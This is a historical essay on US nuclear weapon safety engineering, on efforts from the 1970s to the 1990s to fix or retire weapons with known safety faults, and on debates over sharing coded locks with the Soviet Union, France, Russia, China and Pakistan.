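Spray's division had the basic idea for what Sandia later called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety by mid-1969. Since nobody can predict everything a fire will do to a weapon, the design makes safety depend on a few parts whose behavior engineers can predict.

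1. **The exclusion region.** A strong metal barrier encloses the parts that a nuclear detonation requires, such as the detonators and the equipment that fires them. It keeps out stray electricity, so the circuits outside can short together in any combination without causing a detonation.

2. **The strong links.** A completely closed barrier would make the weapon safe but useless, so the barrier has an entrance for electrical power. Two rugged mechanical switches, called strong links, block it one after the other. One normally opens the way only when the crew shows that it intends to use the weapon, and the other only when the weapon senses the right flight path. They use different mechanisms, so that one kind of damage is unlikely to defeat both.

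3. **The unique signals.** Each strong link responds only to its own pattern of pulses, often 24 of them, and each pulse is one of two kinds. A single wrong pulse locks most strong links in the safe position.

4. **The weak links.** No barrier survives every fire, so at least one part that the weapon needs in order to detonate has to fail first. This is often a capacitor, which stores the electricity for the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, and after that the weapon can't fire even if the barrier gives way.

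The unique signal resembles a PAL code, which must be secret because it guards against people. But the unique signal guards against accidents, so its pattern can be permanent and is usually unclassified. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a maze with no way back, in which every step is a choice between two directions and any mistake leads to a dead end.

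Each of the 24 pulses can be one of two kinds, so a wreck that produced pulses at random would have about a one in 16.8 million chance of getting the right pattern on a single try. But damaged equipment doesn't behave randomly. A loose wire might send the same pulse over and over, or alternate regularly between the two kinds. Mueller and colleagues therefore look for patterns that such regular behavior is even less likely to produce than chance. The pattern also must not be stored in the weapon before arming, because a fault might then release all of it.

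A bomb with this system at Goldsboro would have had a strong link in place of the ready/safe switch, and an accidental 28 volts would not have opened a path to the detonators. The fall might still have operated the other strong link, because an accidental drop can look just like a deliberate one. One of the two links therefore has to depend on human intent.

In a fire, safety depends on the weak link failing before the strong links and the barrier do. Ideally the weak link sits next to the strong links so that they heat up together. Plummer and Greenwood report that first-generation designs, from the early 1970s, did not always have this arrangement, so a small hot spot could damage a strong link while the weak link, a capacitor, still worked. Livermore later put a strong link at the detonators to protect against accidents that tear the firing equipment away from the explosive.

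### Two chances in a thousand

Suppose each of the two strong links has one chance in 1,000 of failing in an accident. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million, which meets Walske's standard.

Now suppose that one failure in every hundred has a cause that defeats both links, such as a manufacturing mistake or a crushing force. The chance of both links failing this way is one in 1,000 times one in 100, or ten in a million. Independent failures add about one in a million, for a total of about eleven in a million. The design's failure rate is now about eleven times the standard, although each link is as reliable as before.

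Making each link more reliable would help less than one might expect, because some failures would still have a shared cause. If each link failed only once in 10,000 accidents and one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, both links would fail together in about one accident in a million. The original links would have done as well if their failures were independent. Removing shared causes is therefore worth more than improving either link, and Sandia National Laboratories lists "independent failure causes among layers" among its design requirements. Weaver warns that independence gets harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

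The starting figure of one in 1,000 is also hard to prove. Supporting it with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and accident tests destroy the hardware. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) argues that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in the same crash, and designers have to assume they come in the worst order.

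Stevens therefore preferred claims that someone could check. He wanted to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in an accident and invite skeptics to prove him wrong. An engineer can measure the temperature at which a capacitor's material melts and compare it with the temperature at which the barrier fails. The safety argument then holds even for fires nobody has imagined, as long as they heat the parts roughly as the designers expected.

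A dispute over the Safeguard antiballistic missile system in 1972 showed the value of this approach. The Army claimed a numerical level of safety for the whole system, but its calculations covered only normal conditions. When Walske asked whether the figure was supportable, nobody from the Army answered. Stevens then told him that the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. Jack Hickman of Sandia later studied the circuits and found that one short circuit from a large generator could burn through a safety switch and set off the launch functions of the Sprint missile. The Army corrected the circuits. For problems it could not fix in time, it required crews to leave the warhead disconnected until they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

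Physical reasoning can't easily show how dangerous an older weapon is. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's California site, had long wanted to set a level of risk for the whole country and divide it among nuclear activities. He also favored estimating safety from test data on components. Such estimates could have helped officials decide which weapons to fix first.

Stevens used probabilities where he had data. In a study of weapons transport that began in 1973, his group collected accident rates for trucks, trains and aircraft and compared the risk of scattering plutonium with and without certain precautions. They found that crashes during takeoff and landing were the main danger, and the government stopped sending its weapons containing plutonium by air. Stevens trusted the comparison between precautions more than the absolute figures.

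### Keeping the plutonium in place

Strong links would not have prevented the contamination at Palomares or Thule, because impact and fire set off the explosive without any signal from the firing circuit. In Project Crescent, from 1968 to 1970, Sandia's engineers first tried to design a bomb tough enough to survive a crash or fire without its explosive detonating. A strong enough case would have made the bomb several inches wider and considerably heavier, which the Air Force was unlikely to accept.

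Changing the explosive was more promising. After examining seven approaches in detail, a joint group from Sandia and Los Alamos recommended in April 1972 that a planned bomb use insensitive high explosive, which resists fire and impact. The group's likely choice was an explosive based on TATB, a compound then at an early stage of development. Insensitive explosive delivers less energy for its weight, so a warhead generally needs more of it.

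Plutonium can melt and escape in a fuel fire even if the explosive never detonates. A fire-resistant pit has a metal shell designed to hold the molten plutonium, but the shell can't survive a detonation of the explosive around it.

The House Armed Services Committee's panel called these the two most important features available for preventing plutonium scatter in aircraft accidents. It recommended both for every bomb and cruise missile loaded on aircraft, and Sandia's electrical safety system for every weapon in the stockpile. Spray's division had worked out the basic design of that system more than 20 years earlier, and the panel saw no technical reason for delay.

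## Why did weapons with known safety faults stay in service?

In the early 1970s, American aircraft still carried bombs and missiles that lacked strong links and weak links. Sandia had designed these weapons before it understood what a fire could do to their circuits. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, spent much of the next 17 years trying to get those weapons repaired or retired.

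### The Fowler letter

By the end of 1973 Peurifoy had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft posed a high risk and needed attention first. He proposed adding the new safety system to four types of bomb. Glenn Fowler, his vice president, agreed and arranged a briefing for Sandia's top managers on February 1, 1974.

According to Stevens, their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Tom Cook, who ran Sandia's California site, and Al Narath, the head of research, argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would do more good in research. They also thought that asking for repairs would suggest Sandia had been at fault. Their view prevailed. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who directed weapons work at the AEC, and got no support from him either.

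Fowler then put the warning in writing, so that nobody could later deny receiving it. His letter to Graves of November 15, 1974, drafted by Charlie Burks of the B61 bomb program, appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). In it, Fowler concluded that every aircraft-delivered weapon in the stockpile fell short of current standards for accidents. Most had been designed for long periods in storage bunkers and a little transport. But since the early 1960s crews had kept many of them loaded on aircraft, where a crash, a fire or an electrical fault was much more likely. Fowler attached a summary of electrical faults since 1961, some of which had operated a bomb's ready/safe switch, the type of switch that had prevented an explosion at Goldsboro.

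The letter asked the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over about a decade and to replace others, mainly the B28 and B43 bombs. In the meantime, Fowler wanted the AEC to ensure that the Secretary of Defense was told about the risk of keeping these weapons on quick reaction alert, and to recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons."

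Some of the weapons were fairly new. The W69, the warhead for the SRAM-A short-range attack missile, entered the stockpile in February 1972. But its development began in January 1967, a year before Carl Walske issued his standards for accidents, so it was already out of date in 1972.

### Studies and schedules

Don Cotter, who had helped demonstrate the first PAL in Washington, was by now the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons. He and Graves went to Sandia, where Stan Spray showed them parts from weapons that had been through fires and crashes. Stevens heard that both men reacted angrily. He thought officials mostly responded to the letter with delay, by demanding a detailed safety study of each weapon. One quick result was that Colonel Richard Brodie, who worked for Cotter, made insensitive high explosive mandatory for the B77, the only new weapon then in development.

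The main study began in May 1975. Working groups from the armed services and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had just replaced the AEC, rated how each weapon's hardware would behave in an accident and how severe and likely such accidents were. Stevens praised the quality of their work, which suggests the study was more than an excuse. The study gave the services and the laboratories a shared ranking of which weapons to fix first.

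Brodie later retired from the Air Force and joined Sandia, where he turned the ranking into a schedule. His November 1977 plan, part of which Sandia National Laboratories reprinted, included several measures that needed no new hardware. The Air Force could stop loading Genie air-defense missiles in peacetime and train with warheads that had no nuclear material. It could also take the B53, a large bomb, off normal peacetime alert. Other weapons would get better electrical safety in the field or at the factory. Brodie wanted this work finished on one of them, the Titan II missile warhead, in fiscal year 1980.

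The Pentagon preferred to wait for new weapons. In March 1979 it endorsed the goal of a safer stockpile but said it would consider refitting old weapons only if this did not interfere with making new ones. It accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17.

There was a reasonable case for this policy. Factories and engineers had limited capacity, and refitting a bomb made it safer but no more useful in war. A weapon due to retire in a few years might not be worth the cost of refitting. Peurifoy recognized this trade-off when he circulated Brodie's plan, writing that modernizing the force with new weapons could avoid the need to "divert resources" to older, less capable ones.

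But the argument for waiting depended on the replacements arriving on time. Fowler had written his letter expecting the B77 to replace the B28 and part of the B43 force, and Brodie still planned for it to replace one version of the B28 in the early 1980s. In December 1977, within weeks of Brodie's plan, the government canceled the B77 because it cost too much, leaving the old bombs in service without a replacement. Livermore blamed the expense on Sandia's safety system, but later reviewers attributed it to the large number of new technologies throughout the bomb.

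Funding was also slow. In April 1980 Morgan Sparks, Sandia's president, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget request left out the improvement program. That fall a Titan II missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas. Its warhead had not received the modification that Brodie had scheduled for that year. A presidential task group under William Clark later found it "distressing" that the government had identified the technical means in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

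Some experts also doubted that the danger was real. In 1981 Major General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general, asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check Sandia's claim that old weapons would behave unpredictably in a severe accident. Smith thought a damaged weapon would predictably stop working, because short circuits to ground would keep power from the sensitive parts. Stevens called this incredibly naive, because Spray's burned circuit boards had shown otherwise. Leaf took the risk seriously enough to improve firefighting at bomber bases and change how alert crews practiced starting their engines.

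Others pointed to experience. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written in 1990 for the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the general safety record "remarkably good" and the nuclear record perfect. Both statements are fair, but there had been far too few accidents to confirm that the weapons met Walske's standards.

### The B61-5 bypass

The B61-5 was the first bomb in the stockpile with the new electrical safety system, but the Air Force planned to bypass one of the system's two strong links because the F-4 fighter could not operate that link in flight. The Air Force had asked for an external switch on the bomb for this purpose. Under its proposed safety rules, crews would turn on the bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it on while the aircraft stood on alert.

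Sandia objected in a letter to the Energy Department's headquarters on December 23, 1977. In the previous four years, several faults in the F-4 had sent stray voltages to bombs, and one had operated a safety component. Sandia saw no compelling operational need to bypass the part that guarded against such voltages.

Officials at headquarters took offense at the letter and told Sandia to send its comments to the department's Albuquerque office in future. Sandia then learned that the Albuquerque office had already approved interim rules without consulting the lab. Jack Howard, by then Sandia's executive vice president, protested in a strongly worded message that safety rules might end up with no civilian signatures. At Stevens's suggestion, the department sent a review group to an American air base in West Germany.

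The group recommended approving the rules. Leon Smith, who had demonstrated the PAL with Cotter and now represented Sandia, recorded his disagreement. He thought crews could wait until the last opportunity before takeoff to use the bypass and still be ready in time. Sandia did not pursue the matter, partly because the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear mission.

The Air Force would have struggled to justify rebuilding an aging aircraft that had only a short time left in service, but Smith's alternative needed no change to the aircraft. It would have kept both safety devices working during weeks or months of alert, and the crew would have had to complete one more step before a wartime takeoff. Counting the modern bombs in the stockpile would not have revealed the safety problem, because the B61-5 had the new parts whether or not crews were using them.

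### SRAM-A

By 1988 the SRAM-A had become Peurifoy's main concern. Fully fueled B-52 bombers carried the missile on alert at bases in the United States, close to runways in daily use. A fire could start when a crew practiced starting the engines, or another aircraft could crash into the parked bombers. The missile's W69 warhead lacked the new electrical safety system. An accident could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion.

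In February 1988 Peurifoy, now a vice president, invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of senior officials from the two departments, to a briefing at Sandia. He sent the invitation through Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programs at the Energy Department, who did not reply. In March Irwin Welber, Sandia's president, raised the matter with the department's under secretary, who agreed it was serious and told Welber to take it up with Wade. Wade and Robert Barker, who now held Cotter's old post at the Pentagon, then exchanged letters that Stevens considered evasive.

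That year the Energy Department also asked Gordon Moe, an executive at a research contractor, to lead an outside review of how it managed weapon safety. The review warned that attention to safety had "waned" and that the chance of an accident would stay unacceptably high until someone dealt with the open issues. The review was not fully independent of Sandia, since Peurifoy was its technical adviser and Stevens was one of its consultants.

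Sandia's managers were still cautious. Early in 1989, Welber's staff drafted a final warning to the under secretary before Welber left office. To keep on good terms with the office Sandia reported to, Welber softened the warning and addressed it to Wade instead, but nobody answered. Peurifoy, meanwhile, had Sandia's lawyers examine whether the laboratory had done enough over the years to tell officials about its concerns, and they concluded that it had.

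The concerns reached the cabinet largely by chance. On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and visited Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy's briefing, he asked whether James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, knew about the problem. Glenn was about to visit a weapons plant with Watkins and said he would raise it then. The Energy Department soon rehired Moe to brief Watkins and Dick Cheney, the new Secretary of Defense. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's superiors at first refused to pay for the trip. Narath, who had opposed the repairs in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a management meeting that day but eventually let him make the trip.

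In the fall of 1989, a new safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council ordered a study of the SRAM-A. The Energy Department's member on the missile's review group had already written a minority opinion that the missile did not meet the safety standards. Barker required the new study to calculate specific probabilities. Stevens distrusted such numbers, and the National Security Archive quotes his view that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known." But by his account, the study, which appeared in July 1990, supported the minority opinion.

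By then the missiles were off alert. When asked about the SRAM-A at congressional hearings that spring, the directors of all three weapons laboratories expressed concern, Livermore's most strongly. In late May *The Washington Post* described their testimony and reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. In early June Cheney ordered it off the alert bombers until the safety study was complete, and in December he made the order permanent.

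Stevens thought it was nonsense to credit the directors. He had heard that the questions caught them unprepared, and Narath later complained of having been blindsided. Stevens may have been right about their motives, but their testimony still mattered. Peurifoy had made the same argument for years, and officials could treat it as one engineer's campaign. That was harder to do when the heads of three laboratories, two of which competed to design warheads, expressed concern before Congress.

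### The Drell panel

That June the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the group. John Foster had directed Livermore and set up its early research on tamper-resistant locks, and Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. The group took for granted that the United States would keep nuclear weapons, so the Pentagon could hardly call it hostile to them. The first steps mentioned in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from their report (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), are the removal of the SRAM-A and changes to some nuclear artillery shells.

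Some of their evidence was new. For about three years the laboratories had been able to simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions, because the latest computers had at least 100 times the speed and memory of earlier ones. Earlier two-dimensional simulations had sometimes been misleading about how an explosion might begin. The House Armed Services Committee's report says that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed, and gives the details in a secret section.

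At the start of 1990, only 25 percent of American weapons had insensitive high explosive, and about twice as many had the new electrical safety system. The panel held up the government's quick repair of the artillery shells as an example, but thought other problems had lasted much longer than necessary.

The panel put much of the blame on how the government reviewed safety. The service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. An Energy Department official chaired the new safety committee, but the law required this official to be an active-duty general or admiral. The chair at the time was a one-star admiral, outranked by some committee members with two stars. The panel called this a career-threatening conflict of interest.

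It recommended that teams with no part in a weapon's design search for faults in it. If they could not settle a disagreement with the designers, they could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. An advisory committee of experienced civilians and retired officers would also report directly to both secretaries. In any dispute, the burden of proof would be on those who said a weapon was safe. This would have reversed the burden Peurifoy had faced since 1974, because the weapons stayed on alert unless he could convince others that they were dangerous.

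The panel also thought it was not enough to take the SRAM-A off alert while keeping it in reserve for a war. In a crisis, crews would load the missiles in a hurry, when an accident would be more likely and its consequences perhaps worse.

### The W88

The panel's most difficult case was a new weapon, the W88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. Each missile could carry eight. To fit the missile into a submarine and still give it the greatest range, engineers had arranged the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor. The motor used a propellant that could detonate, and the warheads used conventional high explosive. If an accident happened during loading, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads from the side. That could scatter plutonium, and the panel could not rule out a nuclear yield.

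The Navy and the designers had settled on this arrangement in 1983. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds as much energy for its weight, so using it would have required a modest cut in the yield of each warhead, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads on a missile instead of eight. Less range would have put some targets out of reach or left the submarines less ocean to hide in. The Navy also handled its missiles at isolated bases, and experts at the time judged the gain in safety too small to matter.

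A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the missile's range by less. The panel estimated the loss at 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4 percent of the maximum range. The Navy normally attached the warheads before loading each missile into its tube. The Navy could also have reduced the danger, without a redesign, by loading the missile first.

Drell and his colleagues thought that circumstances had changed since the Navy's 1983 decision, though they did not say it had been wrong at the time. The new calculations had made the risk less certain, and arms control might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a Trident II with all the safer materials could fly farther than the existing one. Production of the W88 had also stopped because the plant that made its plutonium parts was closed, so there was time for a redesign. The panel asked for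 a national review of whether to redesign it. The United States instead kept the W88, which is still in service with conventional explosive.

### What changed the decisions

Engineers had made the technical case against the SRAM-A long before 1990. The missile's design had not changed by then, but more people knew about the case against it. Later reviewers could rely on the minority opinion as an official document, but it could not override the military majority on the safety group. Moe's review helped to create the safety committee, where the Defense Department had most of the votes. Cheney ordered the missiles off alert only after the hearings and the *Post* article had made the dispute public, and the panel's report gives the same order of events.

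The end of the Cold War made Cheney's decision easier, because a surprise Soviet attack seemed much less likely, but it can't fully explain the timing. The Berlin Wall had fallen in November 1989, and in spring 1990 the Pentagon still meant to keep the SRAM-A on alert.

Political change did much more to make the rest of the stockpile safer. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert, and Cheney ordered the services to eliminate their ground-launched battlefield weapons. These included the nuclear artillery shells, which were too narrow for insensitive explosive. By Stevens's account, the improvement program Sandia had proposed in the 1970s produced only three refits, though early retirements and changes in deployment met its objectives for some other weapons.

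The new arrangements for reviewing safety were less durable. In 1991 Cheney and Watkins signed a joint statement that made safety and security "of paramount importance," as the panel had urged. But over time the agencies sent lower-ranking people to the safety committee, and in 1994 the Nuclear Weapons Council merged it with another committee to save time. Richard Hahn of the Energy Department, one of its original members, objected in writing that the merger would gut the council's work on safety.

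## Should a nuclear state share its locks and safety methods with others?

An accidental nuclear explosion in one country could spread fallout over its neighbors, and a government that mistook the explosion for an attack might retaliate. A nuclear state therefore has a selfish reason to help even its rivals lock and protect their weapons. The United States gave such help to the Soviet Union, France and Russia. It turned China down twice. It refused to supply coded locks to Pakistan, although reports differ on whether American experts explained to the Pakistanis how to make their own.

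Opponents of sharing argue that a government has less reason not to build a bomb if it expects help with safety afterward. They also argue that locks can encourage a country to move weapons out of storage earlier in a crisis, which is largely why American commanders came to accept them. A country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles already has strong protection against unauthorized use, and it might give that up if it received foreign locks.

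A state that teaches others about safety also exposes its own weaknesses. An American engineer who explained in the 1970s why a bomb needs a weak link would have revealed that most American bombs lacked one. The details of a lock could also help someone defeat it, just as familiarity with small switches had helped John Kane at Sandia do so.

The legal objection comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that set off a nuclear explosion before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five may not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help any country outside the five make or acquire them. The treaty doesn't mention locks. A lock for a Chinese warhead hardly fits either prohibition, since China is one of the five. But a lawyer could argue that a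 part built into a Pakistani warhead helps Pakistan, which is outside the five, make nuclear weapons. American law separately restricts what officials may tell foreigners about weapon design.

### Hints to Moscow and Paris

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech in Michigan about American precautions against accidental war, including PALs. He meant it partly for Soviet officials. American scientists also discussed the subject with Soviet colleagues at a meeting in Chicago in 1963 and through Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures who meet unofficially to reduce the risk of war.

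The United States gave up very little by sharing the idea of the locks. McNaughton could explain in a sentence that a weapon should not arm without a code from a higher headquarters. Soviet engineers who heard the idea could design their own switch without seeing any American wiring, and they learned nothing about how to defeat the American one. Washington also benefited if Moscow knew about the locks, because the locks made an unauthorized American attack less likely.

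The Soviet Union did fit coded controls to its weapons, but its leaders had always kept a tight hold on their warheads and might have added the controls without any hint from Washington. The episode is better evidence that a state can pass such an idea to an enemy than that the enemy needed it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws another lesson from the history of PALs, that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Pugwash fits that lesson, but McNaughton's speech in Michigan doesn't, because he could give it without any contacts in Moscow.

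France was an ally, but American law kept officials from handing over weapon designs. From about 1971 the two governments held secret talks on nuclear safety. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, described the method in a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy*. French scientists explained what they planned to do, and the Americans indicated whether their approach was right. This let the Americans help the French avoid mistakes without volunteering a design.

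Engineers can pass on more through guarded hints of this kind than in a speech, but doing so requires repeated meetings and some trust that neither side is seeking other information. The hints can also improve a weapon's performance as easily as its safety. According to Ullman, American help extended to French missiles and warheads.

### Working with Russia

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took part in American exchanges with both Russia and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), he argues that Americans exaggerate how much China gained by theft and overlook what cooperation achieved. He has a stake in that judgment because he built much of the cooperation, but he also had access that few other Americans had.

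Hecker first visited the Russian weapons institutes in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. His memoir for the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) describes a Russian nuclear complex in severe financial trouble and an American government that feared for the security of Russia's weapons, materials and experts. The American laboratories began working directly with the Russian ones. They met as equals, because the Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054.

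In 1994 the two governments added the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement that let their weapons engineers work together on unclassified technology for protecting warheads. It lasted until 2007. Because the Russians already had coded locks, the engineers could concentrate on harder problems with the same colleagues year after year.

The usual objections to sharing were weak in Russia's case. Russia was a recognized nuclear state that already knew how to build advanced weapons, so help with safety could hardly reward it for acquiring them. Its weapons were already deployed, and many in Washington thought the danger of theft was immediate.

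### China asks for locks

After Harold Agnew retired as director of Los Alamos, a Chinese physicist named Yang Fujia invited him to China. Agnew, who had shown the Joint Committee an early PAL, said he would come only if he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. In 1982 he walked through its tunnels, and his hosts let him take rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze.

Agnew's Chinese hosts wanted help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials said the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, which he considered very short-sighted. This is Agnew's own recollection, and the officials may have had other reasons that he did not report. But the treaty was a weak reason to refuse China. China had exploded its first bomb in 1964, so it counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, although it did not join until 1992.

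Hecker made his first trip to China in March 1994. That May, he and his colleagues reported to the Energy Department that Chinese designers had concentrated on making weapons reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. Chinese warheads did not appear to be one-point safe or to contain insensitive high explosive. The Americans had inferred this from conversations and visits, not from warhead designs. If they were right, Chinese designers still had to solve a problem that Los Alamos had faced in 1959.

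Washington again refused to share the locks with China in the early 1990s, this time because the Clinton administration worried that the technology would teach China too much about American weapons, according to a *New York Times* article by David Sanger and William Broad quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007).

In October 1994 Hecker returned with four colleagues and visited the main Chinese weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. Chinese scientists told the visitors that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer before a test ban took effect. Hecker recommended that the two countries' laboratories work together on several subjects, including weapon safety, which his hosts had shown particular interest in.

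The State Department restricted the work to nonproliferation and to safeguards, which meant accounting for nuclear materials and guarding them. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the program. The laboratories held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear materials at an institute in Beijing. Hecker hoped that success with these subjects would build enough trust to discuss warheads later. But because of the restrictions, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapon designers, the people Washington most needed to reach. The director of the Chinese laboratory, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials or related subjects.

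### The word "beneficial"

The program collapsed in 1999. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March *The New York Times* ran a sensational story about spying at Los Alamos and later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. The Chinese government broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

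The concern about espionage had some basis. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W88. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own work than to copy American warheads. But the panel urged the government to study the contacts between laboratories before ending them, because they might help with safety and the control of weapons. Hecker says that Congress and the rest of the government ignored this advice, and that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

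In 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume the work. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research and production, required a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of the American weapons laboratories, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial," because the Cox report had convinced too many people that only China had gained. Qian would not drop the condition, partly because the report had humiliated him and Hu personally. Chinese media had repeated its charges, and many people in China came to believe that their scientists owed their success to theft.

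American laboratories continued to work with Chinese civilian institutes and helped remove or protect radioactive materials near sites for the 2008 Olympics. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing. Hecker believes that methods the civilian institutes learned from Americans also reached China's weapons facilities, although he could no longer see them for himself after 1999. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes later work with Chinese experts, through Stanford University, on subjects such as nuclear terrorism. By July 2026 official engagement on nuclear security had broken down, according to NTI, which was still bringing experts from the two countries together at the training center.

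China improved its warheads without American help. It claimed to have demonstrated a nuclear device with insensitive high explosive in July 1996, in its last test before it signed the test ban. The 1994 Los Alamos report suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If that is true, the American refusals did not keep the technology from China and left Washington no say in how China used it. But the evidence is thin. Hecker later reviewed Russian publications and found that the Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had a long collaboration, which dealt mainly with weapons science rather than safety.

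### Pakistan and the kill switch

American officials debated sharing safety technology with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998, and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pakistan's secrecy made the danger hard to judge. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in the summer of 2001, and in 2004 it emerged that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in the Pakistani program, had run a smuggling network that supplied other countries.

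Sanger and Broad reported in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan secure its weapons. Steve Coll's earlier reporting in *The New Yorker* had mentioned equipment such as Kevlar blankets and high-grade fencing. Many government nuclear experts also wanted to offer PALs, because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department and other officials ruled that this would violate both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Some also feared that it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Lewis, a specialist in nuclear policy, took the article by Sanger and Broad as definitive proof that the United States had not shared PALs.

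*The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2007) points to conflicting accounts of what the United States shared. Sanger and Broad had written that the country "has shared ideas—but not technologies" on the subject, without saying with whom. NBC producer Robert Windrem reported that in 2003 the United States had secretly given Pakistani scientists technology and training to develop PALs. He said American and Pakistani experts had discussed in "table top" sessions how the locks work. Both reports could be correct if the Americans taught the principles but delivered no devices.

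Windrem thought the difference hardly mattered for security, because a country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily build a lock for it. It could matter legally. George Bunn, a lawyer who helped draft the treaty, told CJR that the treaty was unclear about this kind of help, but he thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, would never approve it. Coll said some officials worried that the United States, which was accusing Iran of violating the treaty, would have a weaker case if it seemed to bend the rules for Pakistan.

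Pakistan had its own reasons to refuse American locks. According to Sanger and Broad, the Pakistanis suspected that American hardware might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their warheads.

Pakistan's suspicion that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons was reasonable. Its engineers could have checked that the lock opened with the right code, but it would have been much harder to prove that no other signal could disable the weapon. The command disablement feature in some American weapons does much the same thing, so the idea was technically plausible. The United States could have answered the suspicion only by revealing exactly how the lock worked, which some of its officials were determined not to do. Pakistan would also have had to reveal secrets, because the Americans could not have fitted a lock deep inside a warhead without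 learning a good deal about its design.

According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), Pakistan's Foreign Office described the American help as "rudimentary training and ideas" and some basic equipment, and insisted that Pakistan had "red lines" to protect its own control procedures. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who had worked for the body that runs the country's nuclear weapons, explains the mood behind those limits in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (2009). He writes that American press reports had strengthened a belief that the program needed protection from allies as well as enemies.

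Pakistan relied on other methods. Khan reports that in peacetime it kept its nuclear weapons separate from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Sensitive steps required two people, and in some cases three, and unspecified "firewalls" in the weapons were meant to prevent an unauthorized launch. Pakistan also says it has made its own coded locks, although the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times notes that no authentic information about them is available. Former president Pervez Musharraf said in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts insight into how it controlled and protected the arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

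American help with guards and equipment seems to have worked for weapons in storage. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, credits it with leaving the arsenal "largely safe and secure during peacetime." In a crisis, however, Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, expects Pakistan to move its short-range weapons from their garrisons to battlefield positions, where they would be harder for India to destroy but less safe. A lock inside the warhead would matter most then, although confidence in it might also lead Pakistan to send weapons out sooner.

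### Ideas, devices and trust

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a technological explanation for why the United States shared with some countries and not others. In *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), he argues that a state can share a simple device as an idea, since the other side's engineers can work out the rest. A complex device requires know-how that is hard to write down, so engineers have to pass it on in person. They also have to judge how much they can explain without giving away secrets, which is much easier if they already know and trust each other.

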